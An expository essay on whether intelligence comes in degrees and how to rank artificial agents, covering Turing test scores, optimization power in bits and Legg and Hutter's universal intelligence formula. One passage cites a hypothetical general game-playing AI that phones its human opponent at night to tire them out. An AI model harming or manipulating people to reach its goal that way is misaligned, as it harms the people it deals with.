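# Intelligence as a Matter of Degree, and How to Rank Artificial Agents by It

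## What it means to call intelligence a matter of degree

Many researchers in artificial intelligence hold that intelligence is a matter of degree. Machines, animals and people have more or less of it, roughly as objects have more or less mass, and asking how much they have is more useful than asking whether they have it at all. If intelligence has degrees, researchers can try to measure it and rank machines against each other and against people. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer article for lay readers, John McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who named the field, asked whether intelligence is a single thing, so that "Is this machine intelligent?" has a yes-or-no answer. He answered that it is not, writing that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that researchers had found out how to make computers carry out some of them and not others. He thought a program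 that did impressive work with the mechanisms people already understood should be called "somewhat intelligent".

### A verdict and a scale

The most famous test of machine intelligence, however, gives only a yes or a no. In the usual version of the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably do so. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of alternative tests, Legg and Hutter (2007) refer to the Turing test's "binary pass or fail problem".

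Turing never set a pass mark for his test, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games with language models, distinguishes this prediction from the test's criterion. Later writers often treated the prediction as the criterion. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), they commonly count a machine as having passed if no more than 66.7 to 70% of judges identify it correctly.

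A pass or fail on the Turing test rests on a graded score. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and one of four programs at the same time, then say which was the person. When prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the person 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56%. Reporting only that both passed hides the 17-point gap between them. The two baselines were GPT-4o, at 21%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. But the percentages measure how well a system passes for a person under one set of instructions, which makes them a poor scale of intelligence too. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would score 50%, so at 73% the judges were telling the two apart but usually mistook the program for the person. And although GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA, it is hard to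 believe that it was no more intelligent.

The result of a Turing test also depends on its rules. When Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland in which judges' final decisions over 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This met the experimenters' preregistered criterion for a pass. Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the earlier passes. They may, but Temtsin tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may not account for the whole difference.

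Legg and Hutter's survey describes Matt Mahoney's proposal to get a scale directly by measuring how far a program can compress ordinary text. Good compression requires good prediction of what comes next, which draws on grammar and knowledge of the world. When they wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 for people. The test could therefore measure how far each program was from human performance, at a time when all of them would have failed an unrestricted imitation game.

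A defender of the yes-or-no question can answer that it asks whether a machine can think at all, not how smart it is. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes these two senses of "intelligent", and Turing was asking about the first. One could hold that a machine either thinks or does not, and still grade those that do by how smart they are.

Surveys of opinion also have to choose between asking whether something is intelligent and asking how intelligent it is. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 whether the language-model systems of the time were intelligent, and 29% agreed. They conceded that their question treated intelligence as binary, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett places it on a spectrum. They also cited a worry about the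 spectrum view, which they traced to the primatologist Frans de Waal, that minds may differ in kind without forming any hierarchy. Another question gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked them to tick the ones they considered intelligent. Language models ranked between ants and amoebas by number of ticks. This ranking reflects how many researchers considered each entity intelligent, so near-unanimity about humans doesn't measure how intelligent humans are.

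James Albus, a roboticist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wanted a much broader definition. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, Albus (1991) asked that it cover the range from an insect to an Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer that could ever be built. It should apply to a robot spot-welding a car body, a bee crossing a field of flowers and a person baking a cake. He therefore required only that a system sense its environment, make decisions and control action, which a thermostat does in a rudimentary way. Higher levels of intelligence may add the ability to recognise objects, keep a model of the world and plan with it.

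Albus states as a "theorem" that intelligence has degrees, which depend on computing power, the sophistication of the system's algorithms, and the information and values in its memory. He uses "theorem" to mean a statement that he feels someone could demonstrate, and he offers no proof of this one. Having several factors can also make systems hard to rank, since one may have the faster computer and another the better algorithms.

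### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

Comparing a thermostat with a person requires terms that apply to both. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether a program, an animal or a person. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. A *goal* is what counts as success for the agent. In formal work, the goal is represented by a *reward*, a number the agent receives that measures how well it is doing.

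*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It uses rewards because they work without language. A tester cannot explain a task to a dog in words, or assume that a machine understands them, but can reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do with food. The agent's goal is then always to obtain reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Albus also places the criteria of success outside the system, so neither approach requires knowing what the system itself wants. In his account, designers and operators set the criteria for machines, and natural selection sets them for animals.

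Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero. With fair coins, one head shows half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore averages 50 cents a round, while one that always guesses 2 averages 25 cents, so the first is the better player.

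Now suppose that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads show in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%, so the ranking of the two players reverses. A player that keeps count and changes its guess to suit the coins would do well in both games after some rounds of learning, which is how Legg and Hutter expect an intelligent agent to behave. But we can't say which of the two players that never change their guesses is better without knowing which coins are in use, or how often each kind turns up.

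### Degrees, rankings and distances

Calling intelligence a matter of degree means only that some agents have more of it than others. People who say this often assume, without noticing, two stronger claims that do not follow from it. The first is that, of any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. The second is that the distances between ranks are meaningful, so that a new program can improve on the last one by, say, twice as much as the last improved on its predecessor.

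An *ordinal scale* gives only order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour. On an *interval scale*, equal differences stand for equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. The way IQ tests are scored doesn't show that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in ability, although IQ looks like an interval scale. Modern test-makers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15, which makes the steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 equal in standard deviations. Legg and Hutter point out that the result always expresses a person's standing relative to some larger group.

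As for ranking, a *total order* is a ranking in which any two agents can be compared. A *partial order* leaves some pairs uncompared. One partial order needs hardly any assumptions. An agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one. Here are three imaginary agents with scores out of 100 on two tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
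|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 95 | 72.5 | 77 |

A dominates B because it scores 10 points higher on each task, so it stays 10 points ahead under any weights that add up to one. Dominance cannot rank A against C, since A is better at task 1 and C is better at task 2. Ranking them requires weighting the tasks. Equal weights put A first, by 75 to 72.5, while weights of 0.4 and 0.6 put C first, by 77 to 72. A leads when the weight on task 1 is above 7/15, a little under a half, and C leads when it is below. The six scores provide no basis for choosing a weight on either side of 7/15.

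The averages also depend on the distances between scores, which dominance does not. Suppose the examiners re-mark task 2 on a scale that is less generous at the top, so that C's 95 becomes 80 while A and B keep their 60 and 50. The order on the task is unchanged, but A now beats C under both sets of weights, by 75 to 65 and by 72 to 68. If the marks carried only ordinal information, there was no reason to treat the original averages as the right ones. A still dominates B under any re-marking that preserves the order on each task. Adding a third task on which B did better would end that dominance, so the definition has to mention the environments considered.

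Writers who agree that intelligence is a matter of degree disagree about how to rank systems by it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adopts biologist Michael Levin's idea of a many-dimensional space in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. It proposes to map this space without reducing each system to a yes or a no, and systems can still differ by degree along each dimension. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead assigns every system one quantity on a continuum. Legg and Hutter also want a single scale for all agents, and they call the weighting of different abilities a fundamental problem, which psychologists already face when they combine the parts of a human intelligence test.

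### Vague boundaries and useful thresholds

If intelligence is a matter of degree, the word might seem to mark no real distinction. Luke Muehlhauser answered a related objection in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Several experts had declined to discuss human-level AI because, they said, nobody had defined it properly. Muehlhauser responded with the history of the term "self-driving car", which engineers had used loosely since the 1930s.

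Self-driving cars illustrate how intelligence can be a matter of degree. It is unclear whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as intelligent. A modified 1955 Studebaker could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake for them, but someone had to program each turn beforehand. The VaMoRs vehicles of the 1980s used computer vision to steer around bends but were not fit for public roads. In 1995 a Navlab car crossed the United States, driving itself for 98.2% of the way. In 2005 robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the route's GPS coordinates, and two years later others completed an urban race while obeying traffic laws. By 2013 Google's car had logged more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still had trouble with snow and difficult merges.

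No point in that series is the obvious place to start using the term "self-driving". The lack of a definition does not seem to have slowed the engineers much, and hardly anyone would deny that the Google car drove itself to a greater degree than the Studebaker. It is a mistake, known as the continuum fallacy, to conclude that there is no difference because there is no sharp line. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, warns against this fallacy in discussing how general a mind is. According to the entry, people are far from perfectly general but can still be much more general than chimpanzees. The comparison doesn't require a perfectly general mind or a sharp boundary between general and non-general minds.

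The self-driving car example supports Muehlhauser's point about vagueness but helps less with ranking, because engineers had several graded measures and no agreed way to weight them. They tracked accident rates, speed, the share of time a car ran unassisted and how often it got stuck. Muehlhauser concedes in a note that they could tell each gain was in the right direction, but not how much it would contribute in the long run.

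Intelligence can be a matter of degree and still be given a threshold when a decision requires one. Doctors diagnose a fever above a certain temperature, even though temperature is continuous. Different purposes may require different thresholds, and artificial general intelligence, as people commonly use the term, is one such threshold. In the imitation game, whether a machine passes can depend on which threshold is used. *Who are you?* reports that in earlier work by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while human participants did so in 66%. The same GPT-4 score is well above the threshold in Turing's forecast, which requires interrogators to be wrong at least 30% of the time, but below the human baseline.

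With more than one task, a threshold also needs a rule for combining scores. If the rule requires an equally weighted average of at least 70, agents A and C from the table qualify. C no longer qualifies if the rule instead requires at least 55 on each task, because although it scored 95 on the second task, it scored only 50 on the first.

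## Three ways one agent can be more intelligent than another

Muehlhauser's article for MIRI starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, an informal definition that Legg and Hutter drew from dozens of earlier ones. By this definition, one agent can be more intelligent than another because it achieves more of its goals, or because it achieves them in more environments. Muehlhauser also compares the resources agents use. If two agents do equally well but one needs far more resources, the other seems more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already combined these ideas in the phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Optimization" refers to how well the agent achieves its goals, "efficient" to the resources it uses, and "cross-domain" to the variety of environments in which it succeeds.

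These comparisons all concern what an agent does, not how it does it. Muehlhauser thinks this is an advantage because people mostly care whether an AI performs well enough to replace workers or improve itself, not whether it has a particular internal feature. Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula, but each comparison raises problems even before it is expressed as a formula.

### Measuring achievement in bits

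Agents achieve most goals to a greater or lesser degree, so comparing them takes more than counting successes. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a unit for the degree. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's own preferences. Then find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. A small share means that the agent hit a small target. Finally, take the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that share:

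optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has reached the best two in eight, or one in four, which is 2 bits. Reaching the best 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits, and reaching the best 1 in 100,000 is about 16.6. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because these shares can be very small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

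The calculation uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so unlike an average, it doesn't depend on how much more the agent values one outcome than another. Bits also give agents with different goals a common unit. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't average the *utility* of the outcomes, the number that represents how much an agent values each one. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so we can't tell which of two agents did better from the fact that one averaged 50 and the other 10.

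An observer still has to work out what the agent prefers. If 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, an observer could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by attributing a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens, even counting the description of the goal. Here, describing the goal means writing out all 30 flips, which saves nothing.

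The number of bits also depends on how one counts the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, recommends weighting each outcome by its default probability, meaning how likely it would be if the agent did nothing. Two bits means that an outcome this good had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. A commenter on the review points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, a difference that counting all outcomes equally misses. But the commenter objects that knowing the default probabilities is almost the same as already knowing which tasks are hard.

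Using only the order of outcomes also has a drawback, because it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. An agent that gets the second-best of three outcomes scores log₂(3/2), about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome. The fix fails because adding a catastrophic outcome that has no chance of happening can make the agent's score arbitrarily low.

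A rare result isn't always hard to produce. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require a program to print 10 million binary digits. In one task, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can print one. In the other task, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only because people think of the short program without noticing any effort. It really would be the harder task for an agent guessing blindly. His reply is consistent, but it means that bits measure how rare a result is, not how clever the agent had to be to find it.

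The choice of goal can also distort a comparison between agents. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and build a power station around the sun to double-check that the coin was gone, and it would still score no more than about 1 bit, because half of the possible outcomes already satisfied its goal. A less able agent with a more specific goal could score higher. Bits therefore support a ranking most directly when the agents have the same goal, possible outcomes and default probabilities. Even then, one has to decide whether to add up repeated successes. A robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits each time, or 300 over 100 puzzles, without becoming any better at puzzles. One commenter proposes using the average per attempt.

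Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal against which to judge practical methods.

### The same result at lower cost

Muehlhauser suggests defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". Without the division by resources, natural selection would look very intelligent, because it produced the eye and the wing. But Yudkowsky points out that it had 3.85 billion years and something like 10^44 experiments, and he thinks human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs.

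Dividing bits by energy gives odd results. Suppose one agent achieves 20 bits with 10 units of energy, and another achieves 5 bits with 1 unit. The first gets 2 bits per unit and the second gets 5, so the second ranks higher. But 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million, while 5 bits means hitting one in 32. Anyone who needs the one-in-a-million result would choose the first agent, even though it ranks lower.

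The problem gets worse as energy use approaches zero, because the formula, taken literally, favours agents that use almost no energy even if they achieve very little. An agent that picks an outcome at random will land in the better half of the outcomes half the time, in the best quarter a quarter of the time, and so on. With many equally likely outcomes, it scores about 1.4 bits on average. If picking uses a hundredth of a unit of energy, the agent gets about 144 bits per unit and easily beats both of the other agents.

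The division fails because bits don't grow in proportion to resources. Suppose each run of the 5-bit agent lands at random in the best 1/32 of outcomes. With 10 units of energy it can run ten times and keep the best result, but that averages only about 9 bits, not 50. An agent that can improve its result only by trying again must roughly double its number of tries to gain one more bit.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense. Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive, and gave his own example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. One reason to agree is that going from 40 bits to 80 by blind guessing would take about a trillion times as many guesses, while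 the second mind used only twice as many operations.

Hanson proposed using a *production function* instead, which economists use to describe how much output a system produces from each combination of inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds. Economists can add up steel and labour by their market prices, but two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and nobody sells the memories that a writer draws on for an essay. Market prices also depend on how well the people in the market judge value, so they can't be used to measure how intelligent the whole economy is.

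The remaining option is to compare agents that have the same resources. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering instead of a number. The ranking of two agents can easily depend on the budget. If the 20-bit agent achieves only 2 bits on 1 unit of energy, it ranks below the 5-bit agent on the small budget and above it on the large one. Neither agent is better on both budgets, so ranking them requires specifying how much energy is available.

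### Money, strength and passwords

An agent's success also depends on its resources. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a forum post, uses money as a counterexample to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A billion dollars would greatly increase the author's ability to do this, but not the author's intelligence. Some of the money could pay for an education, but most of its benefits wouldn't come from becoming smarter. Strength, charisma and powerful friends are similar counterexamples.

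One reader replied that money is part of the world, not the agent. In Legg and Hutter's formal version, a tester puts an agent into one environment after another, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions. Any bank balance comes with the environment, so every agent tested there has the same one. The author objected that charisma and strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does. The reader answered that an algorithm can have social skills but can't have muscles, but admitted that the boundary is less clear for agents that are physically part of the world they act on. The author then accepted that the definition works under these assumptions, but pointed out that the informal sentence doesn't include them.

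I think the reader's reply answers the billion-dollar example. A fair comparison must give both agents the same money, body and tools. This rule also answers a case that a commenter raised against Yudkowsky, in which a brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world achieves nothing. Its failure shows only that it has no means of acting.

Knowledge is a harder case. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, and his advantage comes from knowledge rather than wealth. The forum post suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose good plans, whereas wealth mainly helps it carry them out. This test would count the password as intelligence, because knowing it gives the village idiot a new plan. Judging agents across a variety of environments works better, because the password is useless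 wherever that account doesn't exist. But reading and arithmetic are useful almost everywhere, so anyone ranking agents has to either count them as part of intelligence or discount them as prior experience.

### Success in unfamiliar environments

Bees build hives and beavers build dams. Yudkowsky points out, in an example repeated on GreaterWrong, that a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. On this view, people are more intelligent because they can learn to build things that evolution never prepared them to build, even if bees are better at building hives.

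GreaterWrong's entry defines general intelligence by the ability to learn many kinds of task "without those domains being specifically preprogrammed as instincts", so having many skills is not enough. A robot with one built-in program for hives and another for dams would have more skills than a bee or a beaver, but it might be just as unable to build a bridge. To compare the general intelligence of two agents, a tester has to know which tasks were new to each.

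An agent that understands several domains can also combine its knowledge of them. GreaterWrong's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo works towards a win but considers only legal moves. A more general agent with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when tired, and that telephones wake them up. It could then ring its opponent during the night. Each step requires knowledge of a different domain, and knowing about telephones doesn't help an agent that doesn't know about sleep. A wider range of plans can also include unwelcome ones.

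Counting domains is difficult, though. Someone who can drive both blue cars and red cars hasn't mastered two domains, since driving is the same whatever the colour. GreaterWrong argues that many tasks that look different share some of the same mental work. Sailing a ship and forging an anvil would have seemed unrelated to an ancient Greek, but both require a person to control movements and correct errors as they happen. If a few shared abilities lie behind many tasks, an agent that improves at those abilities will improve at all of the tasks, and one can rank it above another agent without deciding how many domains there are. If tasks have little in common, the ranking will depend on how one divides them into domains. Experiments are needed to find out how much tasks have in common.

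Agents can also differ in the breadth and level of their skills. GreaterWrong suggests that a mind could be highly general yet weaker than a human one, perhaps because it lacks the special support that evolution gave people for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. Such a mind would be broader than AlphaGo but much worse at Go. The definition's "wide range of environments" favours the broader mind, but doesn't specify how to weigh breadth against skill.

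### Is the ability to explain all-or-nothing?

The physicist David Deutsch offers the strongest argument that one difference between minds is a difference in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any other mind could, a capacity that an agent either has or lacks.

Deutsch compares minds to computers. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can run any program, so given enough time and memory it can calculate whatever any other computer can. A newer computer may be faster, but it isn't more universal. Deutsch thinks that creating explanations works in the same way. There is no fixed limit on the subjects that a mind can explain if it can guess at explanations, criticise them and improve them. A bee, by contrast, inherits the knowledge of how to build a hive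 and can't explain any of it. In his view, if another mind can explain something that people can't, then people must lack speed, memory or knowledge, and they can get more of all three from tools and further learning. He concludes that a superhuman mind could think faster and hold more in memory, but couldn't think in a way that people never could.

Most of this is compatible with intelligence being a matter of degree. Suppose two universal explainers work on the same problem, and one solves it in an hour while the other takes ten years. Deutsch's claim is about what they can do without a deadline. If they have only a day, the first succeeds and the second fails, so we can compare them by achievement and resources used, as we would any other agents. A creature that lives for 80 years has limited time, so its speed can determine which problems it solves.

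Deutsch's argument conflicts with the idea that generality rises smoothly from bees to chimpanzees to people and beyond. GreaterWrong's entry ranks people above chimpanzees in generality and says that an AI able to rewrite its own code might be significantly more general than people. Deutsch could accept the comparison with chimpanzees as a jump from non-universal to universal, but he would have to attribute the AI's advantage to speed, memory or knowledge.

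The argument moves from calculating to understanding without justifying the step. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every step of another mind's reasoning by hand and reach the same conclusions. But they might not understand those conclusions, just as a clerk can fill in a tax form correctly without understanding tax law. Deutsch also needs the claim that any explanation can be broken into pieces a person can grasp. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the universality of computers.

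His distinction is also hard to test. An agent that will never explain something and an agent that would explain it after a thousand years look the same in any experiment anyone could run. Deutsch may be right about the sharp line, but tests with time limits can only show how far agents get in the time allowed.

### How rival definitions compare

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges six definitions by how well they would support comparisons between people and AI systems. He takes his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. A good replacement should stay close to the ordinary meaning, be exact, lead to useful scientific findings, and be as simple as the other three allow. It can depart from ordinary usage in some cases, as when zoologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding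 whales.

| Definition of intelligence | What Chen finds in its favour | His main objections |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Easy to test, with a long record of use in psychology | Excludes infants and animals; an AI may have seen the questions in training |
| Solving complex problems | Simple and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
| Maximizing reward | Simple and useful for training AI systems | People and machines value the same reward differently |
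| Adapting to environments | Comes closest to agreement among experts | Too broad, since bacteria adapt too |
| Learning efficiently | Testable, and directs attention to how systems learn | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
| Predicting | Easy to check, and helps to explain planning | Leaves out what the agent does with its predictions |

Chen places Legg and Hutter's informal definition under adaptation. He objects that it is too broad, which is fair if the only goal is survival, since tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species. The objection is weaker if the tester sets the goals, because a tardigrade would fail at most of them. Chen also objects to the use of rewards, arguing that the definition favours a greedy child, who eats one marshmallow now, over a patient child, who waits and gets more. But the patient child scores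 higher if rewards are added up over the whole test. Chen replies that a high total could come from luck rather than foresight, but repeating the test in many environments would make luck an unlikely explanation.

He makes a stronger point about learning. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject faster than another but the last 10% more slowly. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on where the test stops, just as the ranking of the two energy-using agents depended on the budget.

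Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He wants a definition that distinguishes between two people who both foresee rain when only one of them takes an umbrella. But the second half of his definition seems to bring back the money objection. Chen rejects problem-solving as a definition partly because a man inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed would solve more problems than he could without it, yet be no more intelligent. The same robot would also let the man benefit more from every correct prediction, because it would give him more actions to choose from, and Chen counts the range of available actions towards intelligence. His definition needs the same rule as Legg and Hutter's, which is to compare the two agents with the same robot or with none.

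## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's formula tests every agent in the same infinite set of environments and combines its results into a single number, its *universal intelligence*. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) sketched the idea in two pages, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) set it out in full.

### Reward in a single environment

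In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent may observe cold, warm or hot, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3. Each action, observation and reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Mathematically, the agent, π (pi), is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and the environment, μ (mu), is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent chooses its actions, so it could be a program or a person pressing keys.

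Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success in an environment by its *expected total reward*, V, which is the sum of all the rewards the agent receives, averaged over the different ways the interaction could go. An environment that runs forever could give unlimited reward, so they include only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. With this limit, they also don't need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones.

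The coin game from the first section doesn't qualify, because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would qualify if a correct guess earned 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guessed one head would then have a V of 0.5.

### Which environments count

The informal definition requires "a wide range of environments", and Legg and Hutter use the widest range they think reasonable. Their set, E, contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward stays within the limit. Without the first condition, the set would include environments that have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in those. The condition still allows for chance, since a very short program can give heads and tails a probability of one half each, even though no program can predict a typical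 series of coin flips.

Some people object that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that standard physics contains no law that is incomputable in this sense. Even if someone discovered one, they argue, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, and an agent that did well across E would probably cope.

### Why simpler environments weigh more

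The environments in E can't all have the same positive weight, because E is infinite and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

IQ tests already reward people for preferring simpler explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Both answers fit the series, and the test counts the one from the simpler rule as correct.

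A sensible guess can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for a yes and nothing for a no, and soon learns to say yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, so they want a test in which agents that expect simple patterns do better on average, even if those agents sometimes fail.

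Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. Program lengths vary from one computer to another, so Legg and Hutter measure them all on a single *reference machine*. Choosing a different machine can change how agents rank.

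An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. The reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, which prevents all the weights together from exceeding 1. The formula multiplies each weight by the agent's expected reward and adds up the results:

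Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. Most of the formula comes directly from the informal definition, but the weight does not:

| Part of the formula | What it represents |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| V(π, μ) | The agent's ability to achieve goals in one environment |
| The rewards in μ | The goals |
| E | The wide range of environments |
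| 2^−K(μ) | The preference for simplicity, which the informal definition does not mention |

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), shows that the score is also the agent's expected reward in an unknown environment drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, so that simpler environments are more likely.

Some critics thought that a "no free lunch" theorem made such a measure impossible. Such theorems show that no search method beats any other when one averages equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they weight environments unequally. They are right, but this means their measure depends heavily on the weights. Without some reason to favour certain environments, adding more of them wouldn't make one agent better than another.

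### Complexity and difficulty

It may seem more natural to weight environments by difficulty than by complexity, since a complex environment isn't always difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations that gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard this environment is trivial, because an agent can succeed by doing nothing.

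Legg and Hutter nevertheless weight environments by complexity, because an agent applies Occam's razor when it tries to work out which environment it is in. A simple environment that always gives the maximum reward is as easy as a complex one that does the same, but an agent that follows Occam's razor should think the simple one more likely. Weights based on difficulty would be the same for both, so they wouldn't match the expectations that Legg and Hutter want to reward.

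This argument is convincing only if the weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor. Someone who wants to know which agent can solve harder problems has good reason to prefer weighting by difficulty. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises Legg and Hutter's measure for using complexity instead of difficulty, and for giving so much weight to the simplest problems. Legg concedes in his thesis that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit", and mentions that a similar idea can work well in programs that combine the predictions of several experts.

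### An example with three environments

Suppose E contained only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex environment and very little in the others. A simple learner does fairly well in the two simpler environments and earns nothing in the third.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Added to its score | Learner's reward | Added to its score |
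|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.017** | | **0.091** |

The learner scores more than five times as much as the specialist. If the environments had equal weights, the specialist would have come first, averaging 0.40 to the learner's 0.37. The specialist's perfect result in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its score, the same gain it would get from raising its reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to about 0.108.

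*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes another way to compare agents, criticises this bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet according to the paper they have almost no effect on an agent's score. This is true of any single one, since its weight is less than 10^−30, but there can be far more complex environments than simple ones, and their weights add up. An agent that earned the full reward in 100 different 10-bit environments would gain about 0.098 from them, which is more than the learner's whole score. The formula therefore gives less credit for narrow skills than for skill across many complex environments.

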